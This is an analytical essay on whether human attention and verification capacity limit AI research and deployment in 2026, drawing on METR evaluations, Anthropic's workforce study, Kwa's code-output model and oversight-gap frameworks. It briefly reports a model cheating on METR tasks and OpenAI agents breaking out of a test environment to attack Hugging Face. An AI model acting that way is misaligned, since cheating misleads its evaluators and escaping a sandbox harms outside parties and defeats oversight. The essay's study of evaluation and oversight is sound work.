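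Hiring more people doesn't remove the delay, because timing a three-month task takes at least three months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons would grow by almost 80% while METR waited.

METR can save time by estimating how long a task would take people instead of paying them to do it. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended work. The new tasks extend the scale, but estimated times are less certain than measured ones.

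Running the tests also takes time. METR gives each model six attempts at every task. In theory the runs take about a day, but software breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review any run that looks like cheating, so the whole process usually takes one to two weeks. METR has too few staff to test every model, and in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without a result.

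Even a precise time horizon would not show how useful a model is at work. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which are more like what a new contractor might do than the job of an employee who knows the company. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. Those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported from its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps show how much error can enter when a forecaster moves from a tidy test to a company's daily work, though they are not direct evidence that METR mismeasured anything, because Naam is criticizing the extrapolations.

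### Who can afford to test

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's website, collected prices for many kinds of test in April 2026. Tests of agents are much harder to shorten than older tests, though they don't always cost more.

| Kind of test | Example | Cost of one evaluation | How far researchers can shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | HELM | $85 to $10,926 | 100 to 200 times |
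| Tasks for agents | GAIA | $8 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Tasks in which the agent trains models | MLE-Bench | About $5,500 | No general method |

Tests made of fixed questions are easy to shorten because many questions give the same information about which model is better. Researchers cut one broad exam, MMLU, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent tasks involve a long series of actions, and each attempt can go differently, so removing tasks loses much more information.

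For the same reason, one attempt per task is not enough. In one customer-service test, agents succeeded on 60% of single attempts, but they succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of the tasks. A company that plans to use the agent every day needs the second number. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on a common set of tests, cost about $40,000 for one attempt at each task, with nine models and nine tests. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would cost about $320,000.

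$320,000 is a lot of money for a university department, and Hugging Face argues that independent evaluators now run out of money before technical ability. It is a very small expense for a large developer. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, it buys about four minutes of compute. If developers know too little about their own models, the price of running existing tests can't be the main reason.

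Outside testers are short of time and access too. Some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Developers could raise that cap at any time, so they are keeping this input scarce. Most testing before release depends on companies giving access voluntarily, although governments have begun to press for independent audits.

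Other shortages are harder to relieve. The head of one testing company told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

When tests can't settle a question, developers turn to weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

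METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and questions whose framing could skew the replies. Its own earlier research had shown that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also had a gap, because AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the risk, long before it automated the whole process.

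METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Much of that evidence became available only after Anthropic released the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the report.

The case shows how far knowledge can lag behind release, even at a company that publishes its reasoning and invites criticism. It also shows that knowledge is unevenly spread. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument depended heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could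 help competitors. More testing would not help the public much if the public never saw the results.

### More proofs than readers

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI producing results faster than they can be checked. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

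The Xena Project found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs coded for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean is the best-known example. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the paper describes, but that is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof.

The other 55% comes to nearly 400 manuscripts. If a specialist needed two working days to check each one, the job would take over 6,000 hours, or more than three years for one person. Few people are qualified to check any given proof in a narrow field, and they have their own work to do. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the rest, because mistakes such as sign errors are found only when someone reads a paper closely.

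Proof code is a good substitute for a reader for checking whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting or whether anyone understands why it is true. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are trying to address the lack of understanding. They say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

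For the 2027 conference, the organizers limited each author to five submissions and made every submission public under its authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November 2026, the public list had 1,665 submissions, about double the roughly 800 that earlier editions drew.

The conference can't double its supply of expert reviewers in a year, so it is rationing them. The limit of five is a quota, and the video discourages submissions by taking up authors' time. Both measures would make little sense if reviewers were plentiful, so they are evidence that checking limits vetted output in this field. But they don't suggest that checking limits how many theorems AI can prove, since OpenAI's model produced hundreds of manuscripts without needing anyone to read them first.

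### Has weak evaluation slowed capability?

Poor tests could still slow capability gains by leading developers to choose the wrong training methods. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model, one that succeeds at 60% of tasks and one that succeeds at 62%. With 200 independent attempts each, the better version scores higher only about two times in three because of chance. With 1,600 attempts each, it scores higher nearly nine times in ten.

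The larger comparison takes 3,200 attempts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid a little under $2 per attempt, so the developer would spend about $6,000 if a program did the grading. If an engineer at $120 an hour needs an hour to judge each attempt, the grading alone takes 80 people a full working week and costs $384,000.

A rich developer can pay for such a comparison occasionally, but it can't run hundreds a month. Cheap graders therefore speed up research as well as training, and developers have a reason to work on whatever is easy to measure.

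A bad grader can undermine both evaluation and training. If METR had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, it would have overestimated the model's capabilities. If a developer makes the same mistake during training, the model learns to cheat.

So far these problems have not held back measured capability much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly even though people have to judge the work. But limits on evaluation have clearly restricted what developers, and especially outsiders, know about the newest models.

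Work that depends on judgement is the most likely exception. A lack of better graders may well be slowing progress there, but the estimate of faster progress relies on benchmark scores, which mostly cover other kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A slowdown in that work could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

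## Is human attention the limiting input inside AI companies?

An October 2026 Anthropic study of its own workforce concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck on its AI agents' output. Anthropic's employees are clearly busy, and its agents spend most of their time waiting for them, but that doesn't show that research would go faster if the agents waited less. The study's main figures also combine two uses of attention, instructing agents and checking their work, and only the checking is oversight.

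### What Anthropic found

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is based on unusually good access to the company. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, it used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews.

By August 2026, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, not counting agents that run entirely on their own. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) puts the ratio in Anthropic's research organization at 19 to one.

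Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Both figures can be true because each employee runs many agents at once. If the six hours include only the time when agents were working, an average employee's agents worked 240 hours in a 40-hour week. Their sessions were then open for a total of 1,200 hours, equivalent to about seven sessions open day and night all week.

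Managing agents has become a job in itself, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Employees write specifications for teams of agents, give them performance reviews, and build agents that sort requests from other agents. In an April survey, 20% of respondents said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

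The agents also write far more than anyone can read. The study estimated how long one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
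| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The reading would take non-technical staff as a whole about half the working week. An engineer or researcher would have more than six million words to read, which is too many to finish even in all 168 hours of a week.

Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output, too, rose as they adopted new AI tools. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people.

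The engineers chose when to start using agents, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. An engineer might well start just as a project begins to need a lot of new code. A low rate of reversals could mean that the code is good, or that nobody has read it closely enough to find its faults.

A company that sells AI agents also has reasons to publicize how much its own staff use them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. Bot Mutiny describes the 22% for meta-work as a share of employees' time, but Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a share of their sessions. The two would match only if sessions spent managing agents took as much of people's time as other sessions.

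### An idle agent costs almost nothing

The 80% figure measures elapsed time, which presumably includes nights and weekends, so it could be that high without a serious shortage of attention. Suppose an agent starts work at 2 pm, gets an instant answer to every question, and finishes at 6 pm. Its user has gone home and replies at 9 the next morning. The agent has worked for four hours and waited for 15, so it spent 79% of the session waiting, all of it outside working hours.

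An AI agent costs little while it waits for an employee's reply. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. A waiting agent costs far less than that because the chips can work on someone else's request in the meantime. A sensible employee will therefore start more agents than they can attend to.

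Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A researcher could keep 50 agents busy by asking each to repeat last week's experiment, which would increase agent hours and reduce waiting time but teach the company nothing.

Some of the demand for attention is also unnecessary. One engineer compared the agents to small children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they do with a bleeding finger. If agents could tell which of their questions were important, the same people could direct more agents. Part of the apparent shortage of attention may therefore come from how agents ask for it.

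A better test is the shadow price of an hour of attention. Nobody has measured this, but we can get a hint from spending. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and had a little over 3,500 employees. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is about $5,500 of compute per employee hour worked. If an hour of someone's attention made that much compute 10% more useful, it would be worth $550, which is more than most salaries work out to per hour.

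The $550 figure is only an average, and much of the compute serves customers without anyone at Anthropic directing it. One more hour of attention could be worth far more or far less. Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in a year, so it did buy a lot more attention, but it was expanding almost everything else too.

Anthropic's reports about its own staff are better evidence of a shortage of human attention than waiting agents are. The company says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Employees also spend 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth and from hiring more non-technical staff, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical employees who don't manage anyone. People seem to be spending more of their day deciding what to do.

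### What happens if coding becomes instant?

Attention would be limiting in the strict sense if every piece of research needed a fixed amount of it, however fast the agents worked. Anthropic explains its bottlenecks similarly, referring to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR compared this kind of limit with Anthropic's figures on code.

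Suppose that before AI agents, a researcher spent 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments, writing and talking to colleagues. Suppose also that AI can't help with the second half, and that each piece of research needs the two in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all 40 hours on everything else. They would complete twice as much research, which would need twice as much code, and any code beyond that would be useless.

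If coding takes a share b of the researcher's time, the cap is 1/(1 − b), which is 2 when b is a half. Yet Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merged code has been added to the company's shared codebase, so the figure excludes unused drafts.

At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. It may be the strict minimum, since extra code might make up for some of the other work. For example, a researcher who can build and test five versions of an idea in an afternoon may not need to spend two days working out which is best.

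The time shares could also be wrong. For the cap to be as high as eight, coding must have taken at least seven eighths of the working week, or 35 hours out of 40. That is hard to believe for a researcher but less so for an engineer, and Anthropic's average includes both. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the figures people told him were reasonable.

Or much of the new code may be worth less than the old. If only a quarter of the new code contributes to research, useful code has doubled, which is what the strict minimum would allow. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

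### Why the elasticity matters less than expected

Kwa models the first possibility with the constant-elasticity function, where the two inputs are code and everything else. For each elasticity, he calculates how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming they divide their time as productively as possible.

| Elasticity between code and other work | How many times faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output compared with before |
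|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | None | At most 2 times |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes, although the elasticity usually matters a great deal in such calculations. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little reason to write more of it. They would have produced eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would have freed nearly half of their week for other things. When code is a good substitute, they move most of their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and it is partly luck that Anthropic's eightfold rise is close to that.

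The table also shows how to estimate the elasticity from how researchers spend their time. Kwa considers it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, so he concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5. If Anthropic measured its researchers' time and found that they still spent about half of it coding, the elasticity would be close to 1.

However, the result is much more sensitive to b, the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take. At an elasticity of 1, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^b, which is 1.9 if b is 30%, 2.83 if b is 50%, and 4.3 if b is 70%. Kwa says he is very unsure about this share and that a more thorough analysis would vary it.

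### Is the extra code worth anything?

AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. With so few developers, the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor of 1.8, its real output has risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold.

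Kwa argues that the switch from concise human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of the growth. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because engineers may also have stopped trimming what the models write. Kwa notes that researchers with very fast agents may have no time to read their code, which could bloat it further. A shortage of checking would then raise measured output.

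AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. In an August 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of this work is valuable, such as the more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. At the other extreme, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo an entire project's statistical methods as a single sanity check.

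When Kwa accounts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the estimated gain in a researcher's output falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. If AI-written code is also 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

All these estimates assume that people divide their time sensibly, but they may not, because directing agents can be more fun than thinking and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, but the trial shows that we can't infer progress from how busy and satisfied users are.

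### Researchers, research and the disagreement at METR

Kwa concludes that coding agents have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and his central estimate is about 2.5 times. The estimate excludes any help that AI gives with the other half of the job. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

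Kwa acknowledges at the start of his note that others at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it is almost worthless, real output has risen only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula then gives a 1.6-fold gain for the researcher. Rush also wonders exactly whom the figures cover.

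The dispute is about the value of the code, not about the mathematics. Engineers or models might be able to settle it by stripping the unnecessary lines from samples of the old and new code, which only Anthropic has, and then judging how much of the remainder anyone needs.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb under which the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, the 2.5-fold gain in output he estimates would make research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take a 3.5-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the gain needed for a doubling at around fivefold. Either figure is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by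 "well short of" a factor of two.

METR estimated in November that the pace of improvement had doubled, but human attention could still be the limiting input. Anthropic had three times as many employees as before, and so roughly three times as much attention available. The pace could therefore have doubled even if each improvement still needed as much human attention as it used to.

The figures for code per person avoid this problem, because hiring doesn't raise them. They suggest that each hour of a researcher's attention now supports more research than it did in 2024, probably around twice as much. Attention can still be the scarcest input, just as phosphorus can still limit a crop that needs less of it per gram. But the attention needed for a given amount of research can change, so a limited supply of attention doesn't set a fixed limit on research.

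### Can AI take over the directing?

How much human attention research needs depends on whether people use it to direct agents or to check their work. A user has to direct an agent when it pauses to ask which experiment to run next, and should check its code when it pauses to ask whether the code is ready to merge. The 80% of session time spent waiting includes both kinds of pause, and "meta-work" includes both writing instructions for agents and monitoring them.

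AI is already taking over some of the work of directing research. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher working with Claude had taken the work in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

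Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that suggests alternatives might help a researcher who is going wrong, but it would be a poor replacement for one who is making good choices. The judge was also a Claude model, which could favour suggestions that resemble its own.

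In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If all the R&D work used to need the same amount of human direction, and the part Claude leads now needs none, the same people could direct about 35% more work. The real gain is probably smaller, because people may have handed over the easiest projects first and somebody still has to decide what Claude should lead.

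In the project on weak supervisors, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring guide, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. A few hours of human direction may therefore have been enough for 800 hours of work. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, a problem that couldn't be detected from the 97% score and took further tests to find.

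### Checking is the part that counts as oversight

Directing agents more can worsen the shortage of checking. If Anthropic's employees answered every agent immediately, so that no session sat idle, the agents could do five times as much work in the same time. The time needed to read an engineer's share of the output would rise from 424 hours a week to more than 2,000. Measured in agent hours, the bottleneck would be gone, but engineers could read an even smaller fraction of their agents' output.

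Reading time is a crude measure of the checking people need to do. An engineer doesn't have to read every line an agent writes on its way to an answer, and a good test can check a thousand lines of code in a second. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for a novel, and someone looking for a subtle error in a program would read much more slowly and might also have to run it.

The code figures suggest that the way Anthropic checks its work has already changed. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code. With eight times as much code per person, reviewing it all as carefully would take 32 hours, leaving one day a week for everything else. So engineers must be reviewing faster, reviewing less, or relying on something other than people.

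An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge, looking for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. People had missed the bugs it caught, so it can catch some that human reviewers don't.

Anthropic's September figures measure oversight separately from how much research AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one measure for the share of research that AI performs, another for the company's ability to oversee agents' actions on its systems and intervene in them, and a third for the division of compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own risk assessors' so they can verify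 its safety practices and monitor such figures.

Measuring output and oversight separately is useful because a company can increase output while oversight gets worse. If employees approve agents' requests without looking at them, agents wait less, each person merges more code, and AI leads a larger share of the research. Apart from reading time, every figure in the workforce study that suggests a shortage of attention would improve, even though the company would have less oversight.

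## What happens when AI work outgrows the capacity to check it?

A plant can't grow without phosphorus, which is part of its DNA, but a company that runs short of oversight can keep producing, because code that nobody has read still runs. The shortage first appears as a growing amount of unchecked work. It slows production only if somebody with the power to block unchecked work does so.

In 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged far more code than they could have read closely, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced training while it improved its safeguards.

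### A formula for the checked share

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the checked share, which is the fraction of output that people or machines verify before anyone uses it:

Checked share = m + (1 − m) × min(1, V/(kG))

Here G is the number of items produced, V is the time people have for checking, and k is the human time each item needs. Machines can do a share m of the checking, such as running a program's tests, at any volume.

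Suppose that m is 0.2 and that people can cover half of the human load. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If the volume doubles, the same people cover only a quarter of the load, and the share falls to 0.4. For a team that starts with 100 items a week, the numbers are:

| Items produced | Checked by machine | Checked by people | Unchecked | Checked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
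| 200 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40% |
| 400 | 80 | 40 | 280 | 30% |

Total output doubles from one row to the next, while the supply of human checking stays the same. Checked output rises only because machines check more. As total output grows further, the checked share approaches 20%, the share that machines can check.

If machines could check nothing, the number of checked items would be the smaller of G, the number produced, and V/k, the number people have time to check. This follows the law of the minimum, with people's checking time as the limiting input once G exceeds V/k. The law can therefore hold exactly for checked output while failing completely for total output. If machines could do all the checking, the share of output checked would stay at 100% however much the agents produced.

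Gan's formula describes only capacity. It gives no error rate for unchecked items and treats all items alike, whereas sensible reviewers would start with the riskiest. A company that checks 40% of its code changes, including every change to its security systems, may be safer than one that checks 60% at random.

The formula also assumes that people spend a fixed time on each item, but Gan's data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, suggest otherwise. Since 2021 the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper, so by that count the checked share hasn't fallen. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Reviewers may have handled the extra papers by giving each one less attention, which a count of reviews wouldn't show.

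### Fewer errors per item, more errors in total

Work from better models may still need as much checking, even though they make mistakes less often. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that where a mistake can do severe harm, people care about the number of failures, and that this number rises if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls. If volume triples and the error rate halves, the number of errors rises by half.

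The increase in harm can be much larger, because busier reviewers also miss more errors. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a year, and 10% contain a dangerous error. Its reviewers catch 80 of these 100 applications and approve the other 20. Then volume triples and the error rate halves, so 150 applications contain a dangerous error. If the reviewers still caught 80%, they would approve 30 dangerous applications, 50% more than before. But the same staff now have a third of the time for each application. If they catch only half of the dangerous ones, they approve 75, nearly four times as many as before.

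Meanwhile, the number of errors they catch falls from 80 to 75, so the office's own records would show a slight improvement. Naito makes the general point that institutions learn only from the errors they find.

Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. In research that Naito cites, promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

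Naito's condition for real review is V × L ≤ C, where V is here the number of items, L the time a proper review takes, and C the reviewers' total time. If the load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the load's growth works better because it multiplies the time remaining.

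Doubling the number of reviewers at an AI company would help for far less time. By Kwa's figures, code per person at Anthropic more than tripled in two quarters. At that rate, in under four months each reviewer would again have as much code to check as before the doubling.

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions that accept work from anyone, such as courts, journals and patent offices. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Such an office can't control how much work it receives, but an AI company can, because its own staff start the agents. If unchecked work builds up at the company, its managers have allowed it to, knowingly or not.

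### Is verification the new binding constraint?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that once machines can produce work cheaply, people's capacity to verify that work replaces intelligence as the limit on economic growth.

Their theory compares two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because a check takes human time and because people may have to wait to find out whether a decision was right. The two costs sort all work into four zones:

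| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing improves, more tasks become cheap to automate, but people's ability to check the results hardly changes, so more work falls into the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first AI products to spread widely made chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

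Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will automate beyond the safe zone because using unverified AI systems will become "privately rational", meaning profitable for the company that does it. They therefore don't expect a shortage of verification to limit automation the way a shortage of phosphorus limits a plant's growth.

Say a company uses an AI system whose work is right 90% of the time. Each good item is worth $100, each bad one does $700 of damage, and a $50 check catches every bad item. Without checks, an average item is worth $90 minus $70, or $20. With checks, it is worth $90 minus $50, or $40, so society is better off if the company checks. But if the company bears only $200 of the damage and third parties bear the rest, an unchecked item is worth $70 to the company, so it will skip the check. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that put such costs back on the company.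 In this example, a company that had to pay the full $700 would check every item.

The two halves of their argument are consistent only if "growth" means growth in useful output. They predict a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars while much of it fails to do what people wanted. Verification doesn't limit measured output in that economy.

They go too far in saying that verification "strictly" caps the useful part as well. An unchecked item that is right is usually worth as much as a checked one, and in the example unchecked work is still worth $20 an item to society. The cap becomes strict when failures do enough damage. If each failure did $1,000 of damage, an unchecked item would destroy $10 of value on average, so only checked work would be worth having. The cap is also strict when the buyer pays for the assurance itself, as with an audit or a safety certificate.

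Early products are weak evidence that verification limits growth, because chat and short code were easy to build as well as easy to check. People now use coding agents to produce far more code than they can read. This is better evidence for the prediction that people will use unverified work than for the claim that verification holds growth back.

### Capacity that nobody uses

Hiring more people to check AI work may not be enough, because a company can have checkers and not use them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing what AI systems produce. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools that would make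 oversight possible, and a company can leave some of it unused because of cost or negligence.

Suppose a company's research needs 1,000 hours of checking a week. Its staff could provide 800 hours, but they provide only 500 because a release date is close, which leaves a gap of 500 hours. Only 200 of those hours would require more staff or better tools. A manager could supply the other 300 by moving the release date. If the company hired more reviewers but kept the same date, the gap might not shrink at all.

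Automation changes both how much oversight a company needs and how much it can provide. Researchers who no longer write code could spend that time on oversight. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. But agents produce more work to review, and their errors may be harder to spot. People who stop writing code can also lose the close knowledge of it that a reviewer needs. If progress speeds up, each decision to train a new model matters more.

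Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will dominate. They propose that companies track, among other things, how researchers divide their time, which high-stakes decisions AI systems take part in, and what those systems are permitted to do. Of their proposed measures, rechecking old work to see how many errors reviewers missed comes closest to showing how much oversight a company achieves. They rate it as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

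They also avoid stating how much oversight is enough, since people disagree about how much money and speed to give up for safety. An outsider could therefore learn that a company's gap is growing even if people don't agree on how large it is.

### When a rule makes oversight bind

Governments and companies made AI work wait for oversight several times in 2026, and the delays ranged from days to weeks.

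| Hold | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, June | Access to its two most advanced models | 19 days |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, August | Development and release of one model | About four weeks until release |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
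| Anthropic's training delay, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's release pause, November | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended |

OpenAI's August restrictions came from its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out what the company must do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It would slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on September 8 that the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier. The restrictions therefore lasted about four weeks, but the release delay could have been shorter, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when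 it would otherwise have released the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the first training pause to both the evidence about Astra and an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterward while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

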